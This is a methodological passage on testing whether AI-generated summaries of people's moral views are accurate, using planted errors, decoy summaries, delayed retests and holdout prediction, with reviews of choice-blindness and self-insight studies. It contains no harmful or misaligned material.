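Debriefing may work better for moral views than for faces, because researchers can show the participant that she excused the nurse in both rounds of the blind repeat, put the original statement beside the altered one, and ask her to think about the case afresh. To test this, they could take the people who accepted a planted error and randomly assign half to be debriefed before the retest and half after it. Including only these people doesn't bias the comparison, because they are selected before the random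 split. With 165 such people, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share of verdicts that changed, but not a difference of five points.

### Asking for consent to hidden checks

Participants can agree in advance to checks that the researchers will explain only later. The consent form might say, "Parts of this study test how people read. We will tell you which parts at the end." People who dislike the idea can decline, and those who take part have accepted, in general terms, that parts of the study may mislead them. The researchers still have to justify the deception and debrief participants afterwards.

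This sentence will make some participants read more carefully, so the catch rate will probably be higher than it would be among people who weren't told that a check is possible. The effect may fade if participants sign the form in the first session and read their summaries a week later. The people who agree may also be more trusting than those who decline, and so may object less. Researchers should therefore report how many people declined.

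### Announcing that a statement is wrong

Researchers can also tell participants that they have altered one of the six statements and ask which one. That way, no participant reads the altered statement thinking that the researchers vouch for it. A participant who fails to find it may still take it for her own view, so she needs to see the answer straight away.

The announcement must be worded carefully to be true. If the model gets 10% of its statements wrong, the five unaltered statements in a summary include at least one error 41% of the time. "Exactly one of these statements is wrong" would then be false for about two participants in five. It is safer to tell participants that the researchers altered one statement and that the model may have made mistakes of its own. Participants can then mark every statement that looks wrong before guessing which one was altered.

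Some people will guess correctly. If a share *r* recognise the altered statement and the rest guess, with a chance *c* of being right, the share of correct answers, *s*, is *r* + (1 − *r*)*c*. Solving for *r* gives:

*r* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose 225 of the 300 participants (75%) pick the altered statement. With six statements *c* is one sixth, so *r* is 70%.

This figure can't replace the catch rate in ordinary reading, because people check harder when they expect an error. Using 70% instead of 45% in the earlier example would lower the estimated share of accepted statements that are wrong from 6.0% to 3.4%.

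If people find 70% of errors when they know one is there but object to only 45% when they don't, then closer reading or an easier way to object could help with much of the shortfall. People miss the other 30% even when they search, so those statements may need clearer wording. The gap between the two rates could also be small, since warnings didn't raise the detection rate in the eyewitness study.

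### Picking one's own summary from several

Researchers can run a decoy test without telling anyone anything false. The participant reads several summaries, knows that only one is hers, and tries to pick it. The others are decoys, which summarize other people's views or state the opposite of hers.

Picking out your own summary is a stricter test than agreeing with it, because a vague summary that suits everybody contains nothing you could recognise as yours. People's readiness to agree with such descriptions is called the Forer effect, after a classroom demonstration. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes giving 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, ambitions and personal characteristics. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came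 from an astrology book sold at newsstands.

The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics from 0 to 5, giving it an average of 4.26, and only five rated it below 4. They were more critical of the individual statements, accepting 10.2 of the 13 on average. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Some students accepted as few as eight statements and still rated the sketch as perfect. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgments of single statements, which is a good reason to ask for endorsement one statement at a time. But even those judgments would have made a horoscope look about 78% accurate. If Forer had asked the students to pick their own sketch from a pile, they could only have guessed.

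Forer also found that people's memories of their ratings changed once they knew about the trick. Three weeks later, 32 of the students wrote down the ratings they remembered giving. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered a lower rating, and no student remembered a higher one. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. Ordinary forgetting may explain some of the change, since 5 was the highest rating and students could only misremember it as lower. Either way, researchers should record people's answers before revealing which summary is theirs, rather than rely on what people later say they thought.

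In the hypothetical study, each participant could try to pick out her own summary from a set that includes four decoys. If everyone guessed, about one in five, or 60 of the 300, would pick correctly. Suppose 180 do (60%). The formula for *r* then gives (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 50%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. About 30 of the 180 correct picks would be lucky guesses, so one correct pick does not establish that a particular person recognised her summary.

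People may also pick the summary that sounds wisest or kindest. Researchers can keep this from distorting the average by putting participants in groups of five and showing each group the same five summaries, one for each member. Suppose nobody recognises their own summary and each person has a 60% chance of picking the same flattering one. The person it describes then has a 60% chance of being correct, and the other four members' chances add up to 40%, so the group still averages one correct pick in five.

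### People who recognised their own judgment policies

Psychologists have used similar tests to study how well people know what drives their judgments. In the usual experiment, people judge many invented cases described by the same characteristics, such as patients with different ages and blood pressures. The researchers calculate how much weight each person's judgments gave to each characteristic, and this set of weights is called the person's policy. They also ask people how much weight they think they gave each one. The calculated and stated weights often differ. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the correlation between them was only 0.34.

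Reilly and Doherty, in a 1989 paper and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), asked people to pick out their own policy from several. People did this far better than their stated weights would have suggested, and the 1989 paper called their degree of insight "astonishing". However, some participants said they had recognised their own stated weights by remembering particular numbers. A participant in a summary study might likewise recognise a phrase she had typed, which would not show that the summary was accurate.

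A later study made this kind of memory much less likely. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), Harries and colleagues tested 32 British family doctors who had decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 invented patients, each described by 13 pieces of information. Ten months later, the doctors saw 12 bar charts of policies, one of which was their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to theirs. Guessing would include the right chart 25% of the time. The doctors included it 48% of the time when the charts showed the calculated weights and 50% when they showed the weights doctors had stated. Corrected for guessing, these figures are about 31% and 33%, so the doctors had some insight, but most probably did not recognise their policy.

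In a second study, Harries and colleagues recorded which information 30 doctors looked at before deciding. This information resembled the influences the doctors reported, but not those calculated from their decisions. People may therefore know what they pay attention to better than they know what sways them. A participant could recognise a summary because it mentions a detail she always notices, such as the dying patient asking a direct question, even if that detail rarely changes her verdict.

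Reilly and Doherty also tested the policies on judgments they had held back. The calculated weights predicted these judgments better than people's stated weights did in almost every case. Newell and Shanks argue that this comparison is partly unfair because participants stated their weights only once, after a long series of judgments, while the calculation used every judgment. Still, people seem better at recognising a description of their judgments than at producing one, which supports showing them candidate summaries instead of asking them to write their own.

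### Opposites are easy to reject

In addition to showing people the values a model had inferred from their chats, Yun and colleagues ran two blind tests with the same 20 participants. In the first, each person read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions. Two of the questions, about wealth and about community versus individual freedom, were the same for everyone. The other three were questions the participant would ask a potential friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" A model wrote one answer as the participant, using the chats, and another using only their scores on a values questionnaire. It wrote a third as someone with random values and a fourth as the participant's opposite. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"):

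| Answer written as | Personal questions | Community or freedom | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, from chats | 4.83 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
| The participant, from questionnaire scores | 4.62 | 4.50 | 4.85 |
| Someone with random values | 3.70 | 3.35 | 3.55 |
| The participant's opposite | 2.27 | 3.10 | 2.85 |

On the personal questions, the answers written from chats scored 2.56 points higher than the opposite answers but only 1.13 points higher than the random ones. Participants sometimes gave random answers middling scores because those answers were pleasant or general enough to suit anyone. Using only opposites as decoys would have made the model look much more discerning than using random profiles.

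When Yun and colleagues asked whether an answer was "like me", participants' ratings reflected familiar wording and personal details as well as values. One participant was pleased to find national parks and her fear of heights in an answer. But answers written from questionnaire scores, without the chats, did nearly as well, so familiar details can't explain most of the gap between the participants and their opposites. In a decoy test, the same model should write all the summaries in the same style and leave out details that would identify the owner.

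In the second test, participants chose between unlabelled charts of values. They compared the chart of their own questionnaire answers with its opposite, the model's chart with its opposite, and finally the two real charts with each other. In the last comparison, 15 of the 20 participants chose the chart of their own answers. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

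Some of the five who chose the model's chart may not have been mistaken. One realised she had misread some survey questions. Another thought Korean respondents tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and said she might answer more decisively if she took the survey again. A person who rejects a record of her own answers may be correcting it, so researchers should ask for her reasons before counting the choice as an error.

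After the blind comparison, participants could read the model's reasoning for each predicted answer. One man, who had preferred the chart of his own answers, had given 5 out of 6 to a statement about the importance of his country being secure and stable. The model predicted 2, explaining on his behalf that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine. Nobody had planted the error or hidden its source, yet a fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer. Recognition tests should therefore come before any explanation of the summary.

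### Making decoys close enough

A participant may pick her summary over its opposite even if some details of her summary are wrong. Suppose the model gets two of its six statements about her views wrong. The opposite summary has four wrong statements, so she will sensibly pick the first, and the researchers will record a success even though a third of her summary is false.

Summaries of people with similar views make better decoys, but they can be too similar. With a baseline disagreement of 12%, a participant's own verdicts on 20 cases will differ between rounds on two or three. If someone else's verdicts differ from hers by only that much, they match hers about as well as her own do a week later, and picking that person's summary is hardly a mistake. Researchers could start with people who differ from the participant on five to seven of the 20 cases. They should report how they chose the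 decoys, because a score of 60% means much more when the decoys come from people with similar views than from people with opposite ones.

To test one detail, researchers can show a participant two versions of a statement and ask which describes her better. "Lying is acceptable when the truth would only cause pain" might appear beside "Lying is acceptable when the truth would only cause pain and nobody has asked for it". A participant who guesses has a one in two chance of picking the model's version. Testing all six statements this way requires her to read twelve sentences, compared with thirty for five full summaries. The altered version works like a planted error, except that the participant knows one of the two is not the model's account of her. If she prefers it, she may have misjudged her own view, or the researchers may have accidentally corrected a mistake in the model's account.

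## Asking again after a delay

A participant can catch a planted error and pick out her own summary from five, yet still judge the nurse differently afterwards because of something she read. A delayed retest can show whether her verdicts moved towards the summary and stayed there, but it is much harder to tell whether a lasting change was an improvement.

### Running the retest

In the hypothetical study, participants could judge the 20 repeated cases again one week after reading their summaries, and once more two weeks later. The blind repeat also followed a one-week gap, so researchers can compare the changes at the first retest with the baseline disagreement of 12%. Over three weeks, more verdicts may change unprompted, and researchers can tell how many only from cases or people that received no feedback.

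Participants should judge the cases before anyone reminds them of the summary, so the invitation shouldn't mention it and they shouldn't have a copy to reread. As in the blind repeat, the original cases and questions should stay the same, though mixing in new cases makes the old ones less conspicuous. Once the verdicts are in, researchers can show the summary again, ask whether participants still endorse it, and ask about any changes of mind.

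The retest also needs control items about views that haven't been fed back to the participant. The model could write eight statements for each participant, and the researchers could show her six chosen at random. Cases that bear only on the two withheld statements would be her controls. The choice has to be random, because researchers who withheld the statements that looked doubtful would be comparing firm views with shaky ones. The withheld statements should also concern different topics from the others. If a statement about lying changes how people judge broken promises, their verdicts on a control case about promises will change too, and the effect of the feedback will look smaller than it is.

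### What short and long intervals confound

After a few minutes, a participant still remembers the summary and her endorsement of it. She may excuse the nurse's lie because she has just agreed that such lies are acceptable, without having changed her view. A retest this soon therefore can't distinguish a change of view from the effects of memory and a wish to be consistent.

A longer interval weakens both, but more people drop out, and answers have more time to change through conversations, news, further thought or ordinary instability. If a participant has returned to her old verdict after three weeks, she may have forgotten the summary, or a friend may have talked her out of it.

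Some changes have little to do with the length of the delay. *Not just spontaneous remission*, a review of why people's symptom ratings fall before treatment starts, separates the effects of time from reactions to being measured and from regression towards the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more typical ones. Regression can also mislead a study of summaries. If a participant condemned the clerk by mistake in the first session, the model may write that she disapproves of leaks. When she later excuses him, she seems to have moved away from her summary, though she has only stopped making the mistake. Researchers can remove most of this effect by analysing only the cases on which she gave the same verdict in both rounds before the feedback.

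### Altered political opinions a week later

The Lund group followed altered answers over time in two experiments. For *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues recruited 150 people on a university campus and analysed data from 140. On a tablet, each participant marked how far they agreed with 12 statements about health care, education and the environment, and how certain they were. One statement was that the Swedish state should take over schools from municipalities.

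An experimenter then went through four of the answers with the participant. The software had moved two of these answers across the midpoint, to a random point between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85% of the scale. Half the participants only acknowledged each answer, by reading the statement aloud and saying where their mark was and what it meant. The other half also explained why they held that view. Everyone could change an answer at any time.

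A few minutes later, participants filled in a paper survey that mixed six of the old statements with six new ones. The experimenter told them that some statements might reappear because they all came from the same bank. They completed a similar survey about a week later, and only then learned about the alterations.

Participants corrected 48.4% of the 277 alterations. In a replication, 232 people corrected 50.4% of 464 alterations. The table shows the share of later answers that were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's original position. The row for all altered answers combines accepted and corrected ones in proportion to their numbers.

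| Answer shown to the participant | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Replication, minutes later | Replication, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| All altered answers | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |
| Unaltered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

Participants accepted more of the alterations that concerned weakly held views. In the first experiment, they had rated their certainty at 56 out of 100 for the answers whose alteration they accepted and 70 for those they corrected. In the replication, the figures were 58 and 77. Someone who barely agrees that the state should run schools may barely disagree a week later, even without any feedback. The difference between the 41% and the 12% therefore doesn't show that accepting an alteration more than triples the chance of a reversal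 a week later. Comparing accepted with corrected alterations has the same problem, because the corrected ones concerned firmer views.

Strandberg and colleagues randomised which of the target statements the software altered, so the altered answers as a whole, accepted or not, can be compared with the unaltered ones. On this comparison, the alterations raised the share of reversals a week later by 14 percentage points in the first experiment and 10 in the replication. These effects are substantial for a single exposure, but much smaller than the gap between 41% and 12%.

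The distances show the same pattern. In the first experiment, altering an answer moved the participant's next rating an average of 12.8 mm towards the altered position on a 100 mm scale. A week later, 4.6 mm of that shift remained. In the replication, the shift was 12.1 mm, of which 7.3 mm remained.

These averages include alterations that people corrected, which probably had little effect. If they had none, dividing the shift by the share of alterations accepted gives the average effect of an accepted one. After a week, that is 4.6 / 0.516, or about 9 mm, in the first experiment and 7.3 / 0.496, or about 15 mm, in the replication. The true figures may be slightly lower, because some corrected alterations also seem to have shifted people's answers. Among participants in the replication who had to explain their answers, those who took longer to correct an alteration moved further towards it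 afterwards. Strandberg and colleagues had the impression that these people often began to defend the altered answer before correcting it.

Memory may explain much of the early shift. Within minutes, people who accepted an alteration had moved about halfway from their own mark to the altered one. Strandberg and colleagues point out that this would happen if people remembered both positions and gave them equal weight. On this account, the participants were being reasonable, because the altered mark looked like good evidence of their own opinions. A summary that carries a participant's name is the same kind of evidence.

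### Whether explaining an answer entrenches it

Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who had explained it moved further toward it than those who had only acknowledged it. Across both experiments, people who gave an explanation had shifted by about 30 mm within minutes and 20 mm after a week, compared with about 20 mm and 10 mm for the others. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people can come to hold a view partly by making up reasons for it.

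The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of the alterations themselves. Participants who had to explain their answers corrected about 10 percentage points more of the alterations in each experiment. If explaining helped them notice changes to their firmer views, the alterations they still accepted would have involved weaker views, which may shift more easily. A comparison that includes every altered answer avoids this problem. It shows that explaining added only 3.0 mm to the shift in the first experiment and 3.4 mm in the replication, each with a standard error of more than 3 mm, so explaining may have made no difference overall. It could also help people catch some errors while entrenching others, so that the two effects partly cancel out.

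When people accepted the alteration, the length of the explanation made no detectable difference. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, suggests that people's committing to a view aloud may matter more than how many arguments they find for it.

Explaining an altered answer may change what people say later even if they know the answer isn't theirs. In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues asked 145 students about experiential avoidance, the habit of avoiding unpleasant experiences even when they would be useful. The students, randomly assigned to three groups, then explained three answers each. One group explained their own answers, another explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less avoidance, and the third knowingly explained hypothetical answers altered in the same way. A week later, both groups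 that had explained altered answers reported less avoidance on those three items.

Olson and colleagues found no large difference between the deceived students and the others, but their groups averaged fewer than 50 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. They propose that believing an answer is your own can change your view, and so can explaining it. If so, asking participants to justify every statement in a summary is a risky way to check whether they have read it, because justifying a statement may lead them to agree with it. Researchers who want explanations could ask for them on a random half of the statements and compare the two halves at the retest, or wait to ask until participants have given their final verdicts.

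### Preferences that faded and memories tested too soon

Strandberg and colleagues found that the effect of an alteration partly lasted. Taya and colleagues, who swapped photographs of faces, found that it disappeared. About six minutes after choosing between the faces, their participants rated each one for attractiveness. The table shows how much higher they rated the face they had really chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings:

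| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Participant saw neither face again and gave no explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Participant explained the choice with the chosen face on screen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Participant explained the choice with the rejected face on screen | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, people's preferences had moved towards the face they believed they had chosen. By the second round, the three figures were almost identical.

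The difference from the political study has several possible explanations. Taya and colleagues waited 16 days on average, more than twice as long. If the shifts in political opinion had kept fading at the same rate for a second week, only about 2 mm would have been left in the first experiment and 4 mm in the replication. The face study was also small, with only 25 of its 32 participants returning, and a third of the original effect could have survived without showing up in their ratings. People may also care less about a stranger's face than about a school policy, and so have less reason to hold on to a new opinion of it.

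Taya and colleagues had also explained the trick on the first day, so their face study can't show how long the preferences would have lasted if nobody had corrected them. *Debriefing works* reports that debriefing had undone the effects of false news stories at a follow-up one week later, although Nakamura and Kawabata found that a preference for faces survived an immediate explanation.

*Self-delivered misinformation* reports what looks like a much stronger effect on memories of a crime. After watching a four-minute film of a kidnapping, 54 people marked how far they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses". The researchers altered three of each person's answers and then discussed them with that person. In a second questionnaire, people's answers had moved towards the altered version for 68% of the alterations they had accepted. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed at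 all.

But participants filled in the second questionnaire straight after the discussion, so the 68% shows that an accepted alteration carries over into the next report but doesn't show that it lasts. The researchers acknowledge that people may have been repeating what they thought they had said instead of remembering the film differently. They also removed eight people who suspected their answers had been tampered with, and the comparison again leaves out alterations that people corrected. The difference between the 68% and the 19% is partly due to these exclusions.

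The same paper cites experiments by Sagana and colleagues in which people identified suspects from photographs, had some of their choices altered and chose again 24 hours later. Only two of 37 people chose differently the second time, and neither switched to the altered choice. This is weak evidence against lasting effects, because hardly anyone had accepted an alteration.

Reports of one's own health seem to behave more like political opinions. In *Misinformation increases symptom reporting* (2011), Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters falsely told 78 students that they had rated two of their psychological symptoms fairly high. Most (63%) didn't notice the discrepancy, and a week later those students rated the symptoms higher than they had at first.

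The direction of the alteration may matter. In *Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation* (2018), the researchers raised one of each student's symptom ratings and lowered another. Students accepted 82% of the raised ratings and 67% of the lowered ones. Some days later, they tended to rate the raised symptom higher themselves, but the effect of lowering a rating was less clear. A study of moral views should therefore make some statements stricter and others more lenient. If people adopt flattering alterations more readily than unflattering ones, a study that plants only one kind will give a misleading estimate of how suggestible they are.

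### What a lasting change means

When a participant's verdict moves towards the summary and then moves back, the feedback may have had a passing effect, but random slips can produce the same pattern. In the hypothetical study, participants give the same verdict in both rounds before the feedback on about 5,280 of the 6,000 repeated cases. Even if the feedback had no effect, an error rate of 6.4% would make about 360 of those verdicts differ at the first retest, and about 315 of these would return to the original verdict at the second.

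The other 45 changes would last by chance. If 150 lasted, about 105 would need another explanation. The summary may have implanted an error, or it may have prompted people to think again and reach a view they can defend.

How long a change lasts doesn't show whether it was an error or a discovery. In *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, researchers suggested to soldiers that something had happened on their deployment when it had not. Of 213 who said at the time that they had not experienced it, 55 (26%) reported seven months later that they had. Changes can also last without any false feedback. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, people rated holiday destinations and then made hypothetical choices between them. The choices still affected their ratings two and a half to three years later. Few people would call that an error, but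 the participants had hardly discovered anything about the destinations.

Comparing true with altered feedback gets further. *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* used a design close to a summary study. Eighty people completed a symptom checklist twice, and in between, a bogus computer program that supposedly analysed their answers gave them feedback on randomly selected ratings. Four of the ratings it reported were accurate, and served as controls. In the hypothetical study, researchers could compare statements they withheld, statements they showed as the model wrote them and statements they altered to mean the opposite. The results might look like this, for cases on which the participant had given the same verdict twice and the original statement fits that verdict:

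| Statement that bears on the case | Original verdict a week later | Original verdict three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 93% | 92% |
| Shown as written | 96% | 93% |
| Shown with the opposite meaning | 80% | 87% |

Here the true statements raised agreement with the original verdict by 3 percentage points, and the altered ones lowered it by 13. After three weeks, the rise had shrunk to 1 point and the drop to 5. Because the researchers chose at random which statements to alter, the remaining 5-point drop must, apart from sampling error, come from reading the altered statements rather than from reflection that would have happened anyway.

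The comparison also bears on the genuine statements. If people hold on to altered statements as firmly as to genuine ones, their continued agreement with a genuine statement weeks later is weak evidence that it describes their view, since they would have kept its opposite too. If only the altered statements lose their effect, something other than the label probably supports the genuine ones, such as the participant's own reasons. The figures in the table can't settle this, because 93% of verdicts stayed the same without any feedback, which left little room for genuine statements to raise that rate. Cases on which a participant gave different verdicts in the two blind rounds would be more informative, since her next verdict could easily go either way.

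Judgments about related cases offer a further clue, because a participant who has reconsidered when lying is acceptable should judge other lies differently too. In the study by Olson and colleagues, the shift on the three explained items did not extend to other items on the same scale, which looks more like a change in particular answers than a new outlook. But people who revise a view for good reasons don't always apply it to other cases, and someone who has fully absorbed a false statement may apply it consistently.

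These comparisons do not show which participants changed their minds for good reasons. Some who moved towards an altered statement may have thought about it carefully and found it convincing. Asking them why is of limited use, because people defend altered answers fluently. It is still worth asking after the last verdicts are in, because a participant may name a fact about the case that she had overlooked, and researchers can check whether she had. Without such evidence, researchers can report how many changes the feedback caused and how many lasted, but not how many were improvements.

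### Dropout and events between sessions

Some participants won't come back. In Strandberg and colleagues' replication, 32 of 264 people missed the last session or had faulty equipment. *Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation* lost 5 of 60 people, and the face study lost 7 of 32.

Dropout biases a comparison least when every participant has both kinds of item. In the political experiments, each person saw altered and unaltered answers, so anyone who left removed both from the data. The remaining answers were still comparable, although the result applies only to the kind of people who return. Dropout could more easily bias the comparison between explaining and acknowledging, because different people did each. If having to defend their opinions aloud discouraged some participants from returning, the two groups would no longer be alike.

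Suppose 150 people read a statement about leaks, another 150 do not, and 30 leave each group before the retest. Of the 120 who remain in each group, 30 readers (25%) and 18 non-readers (15%) have changed their verdict on the clerk, a difference of 10 percentage points. If all the missing non-readers had also changed and none of the missing readers had, the true figures would be 20% for readers and 32% for non-readers, and reading the statement would have made people less likely to change their verdict. If the missing people had done the reverse, the figures would be 40% and 12%. Neither extreme is likely, but losing a fifth of the sample is enough to hide the direction of the effect. Researchers should report this range and check whether those who left had accepted more statements, or given less steady verdicts, than those who stayed. Paying most of the fee at the final session would keep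 more people in the study.

Events outside the study can change verdicts too. If a newspaper exposes a fraud with the help of a leaked file, many participants may judge the clerk less harshly. Control cases about lying would not reveal this change, because the news has nothing to do with lying. Researchers need to compare verdicts on the clerk between people who were shown a statement about leaks and people who weren't, since both groups will have seen the same news. Starting participants in different weeks also helps, because then a single story can't fall between the same two sessions for everyone.

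Some events during the delay are consequences of the feedback. A participant may tell her husband that, according to the summary, she approves of lying, and change her mind when they argue about it. In the random comparison, this change correctly counts as an effect of the summary, even though her husband persuaded her.

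## Testing an endorsed summary against earlier case verdicts

If a summary describes a participant's moral views, someone who has read only the summary should be able to predict her verdicts on cases the model never saw. Researchers can test this without relying on her to check the summary or report errors, because she gave those verdicts before it was written.

### Running the test

Researchers should choose at random which 20 of the 40 cases to hold out, but keep very similar cases in the same group. If the model was given a participant's verdict excusing the nurse's lie, and the held-out cases include a doctor who tells almost the same lie, a correct prediction about the doctor may show only that the summary repeats the verdict on the nurse.

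Held-out verdicts can also leak into the summary during feedback. A participant who corrects a statement may give a held-out case as her reason, and the model may then work that case into the new wording. Researchers should drop any case she mentions from the test. They should also score both the model's first draft and the endorsed version, to check whether the feedback made the summary worse at predicting her earlier verdicts.

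A predictor who has seen none of a participant's verdicts reads her summary and predicts, for each held-out case, whether she judged the act permissible. The score is the share of correct predictions. A second predictor predicts the same verdicts from the summary of another participant, chosen at random, and neither predictor knows whose summary they have. The comparison is needed because people agree about many cases. If nearly everyone condemns a salesman who lied about a car's brakes, a predictor can get that verdict right from almost anybody's summary.

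With 300 participants, the average score has a margin of error of only about one percentage point. But if the predictor gets 15 of one participant's 20 verdicts right, the margin on that participant's score is about 19 points, so researchers can't use the test to identify which participants have poor summaries.

### Choosing the predictor

Other people make good predictors because they have to rely on the ordinary meaning of the summary's words. Their main weakness is that they may fill gaps in the summary with their own opinions. To check for this, researchers can ask predictors to judge the cases themselves after predicting, then see whether their wrong predictions tend towards their own verdicts. Two predictions for each of the 6,000 held-out verdicts would take 100 hours at half a minute each and cost $1,200 at $12 an hour.

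A language model is much cheaper, but it may predict what most people would say instead of using the summary. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had a model predict how 1,052 Americans answered surveys, using transcripts of two-hour interviews with them. In a November 2026 revision, they checked whether the model was predicting the particular person. Given only a few demographic facts, the model matched the person's answers 61% of the time, but it matched the answers it gave with no information 75% of the time. Given the interview and the person's other survey answers, it matched the person's answers 73% of the time and its no-information answers 64% of the time. Researchers who use a model to test summaries should compare its predictions with and without the summary.

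Average accuracy can hide this problem. Park and colleagues also trained a model on participants' answers and had it predict their choices in economic games. Its average error was smaller than that of the untrained models, but it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

A model may also pick up cues in the summary that a human reader would not, especially if the same model wrote it. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They had one model write "value profiles", short descriptions of the values that might explain a person's ratings, and trained a second model to predict other ratings from them. They didn't train the first model, so that it would keep writing in ordinary language. They then showed a model two profiles and two sets of predicted answers, and asked it to match them. It was right 80% to 96% of the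 time, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions therefore seem to follow from the plain meaning of the profiles. However, the researchers used the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, and no people took this test.

The participant is the least suitable predictor for this test, because she may remember her verdicts and she knows things about her views that the summary leaves out. But her predictions can help explain a low score. Suppose she is asked what the summary implies for each case, not what she thinks of the case, and she gets 85% right while strangers get 75%. She is probably reading something into the summary's statements that their wording doesn't convey.

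### The ceiling is higher than the repeat rate

Suppose participants' own summaries predict 75% of their held-out verdicts, other people's summaries predict 60%, and 88% of verdicts stay the same in the blind repeat. Participants' own summaries are then 15 percentage points better than the 60% baseline. To judge whether that is a lot, researchers need to know how high the score could have been.

It is tempting to answer 88%, on the grounds that no summary could predict a participant better than she predicts herself. The summaries would then cover 15 of the 28 available points, or 54%. But the blind repeat compares two verdicts, and a slip in either one can make them differ. A perfect summary would always give her settled verdict, so it would miss only when the recorded verdict was a slip. Under the independent-error model, 12% disagreement means a slip rate of 6.4%. The ceiling is therefore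 93.6%, and the share of the gap that the summaries cover is:

(75 − 60) / (93.6 − 60) = 45%

Machine learning researchers often make the same mistake by treating the rate at which two human annotators agree as the best score a model could achieve. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to argue that a model can score higher.

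The 93.6% figure depends on the error model's assumptions. If participants repeated some verdicts from memory, the real slip rate could be 7.8%, as in the earlier example, and the ceiling 92.2%. If some had really changed their minds between rounds, the slip rate could be 4% and the ceiling 96%. Across this range, the summaries would cover between 42% and 47% of the gap, so the result doesn't change much.

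The choice of baseline matters more, because someone else's summary can mislead a predictor who might have done better with no summary at all. If guessing the majority verdict on every case gave 68%, the summaries would add only 7 points and cover 27% of the gap. Researchers should report both comparisons, since the first tests whether a person's own summary predicts their verdicts better than a stranger's does, and the second tests whether it predicts them better than guessing the majority verdict.

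The ceiling also varies between people. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on some of each participant's choices between kidney patients and tested it on the rest. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted between sessions than for people who were steady in both. A summary may therefore score badly because the participant's verdicts are unsteady. Dividing participants into a few large groups by steadiness, and calculating a ceiling for each, would show how much of the shortfall unsteadiness explains.

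### Scaling accuracy by self-agreement

Park and colleagues' original paper is the best-known attempt to adjust a model's prediction accuracy for people's inconsistency. Participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, then answered them again two weeks later. The model predicted 68.85% of answers correctly, and participants repeated 81.25% of their own. The paper divided the first figure by the second to get a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85, and described the model as reproducing people's answers 85% as accurately as they did themselves.

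That describes the ratio fairly, but the model reached a little over three quarters of the best possible score, not 85%. The best possible score is roughly the square root of the repeat rate, or 90%, because two slips rarely produce the same wrong answer when a question has several options. The ratio also counts answers that anyone could have guessed. A model given only people's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same ratio.

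The 2026 revision reports raw accuracy with more useful comparisons. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted 72.8% of answers from the interviews and surveys combined. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers, and guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3% of the time. With a ceiling of about 89%, the model covered about 45% of the gap between that guess and the ceiling. Using the repeat rate as the ceiling would have given 67%. For personality scores, the original version divided by the retest correlation. The revision instead uses Spearman's correction, which uses square roots in the same way as the ceiling here.

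### How well written descriptions predict

Park and colleagues' interviews averaged about 6,500 words, far more than a six-statement summary. A much shorter description can do nearly as well if it has the right content. When a model turned the interviews into bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Some of that accuracy comes from looking up answers, since the interviews directly answer about one survey question in ten.

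Descriptions that people wrote themselves did far worse. After the interview, each participant wrote a short paragraph about their background, personality and demographic details. Predictions from these paragraphs were right 59.7% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common answer, which was right 59.3% of the time. The participants presumably agreed fully with what they had written. But the paragraphs didn't cover their views on the survey topics, so this result isn't evidence that people's accounts of their moral views would predict their answers as poorly.

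Sorensen and colleagues tested value profiles, which are closer to moral summaries. Each profile was based on a rater's example ratings, and the datasets included ratings of hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and political questions. The study measured how much more accurately a model predicted a rater's held-out ratings when it had the profile than when it had no information about the rater. On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the example ratings. One of those four datasets contained moral judgments, but its "raters" were values, rights and duties treated as if they were people.

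For toxicity and political opinion, giving each person the best-fitting of eight shared profiles worked about as well as giving them their own. A summary can therefore predict a participant's verdicts far better than a random stranger's summary does and still describe only a type of person. To check for this, researchers could add a third comparison, with the summary of the participant whose verdicts on the other 20 cases were most similar.

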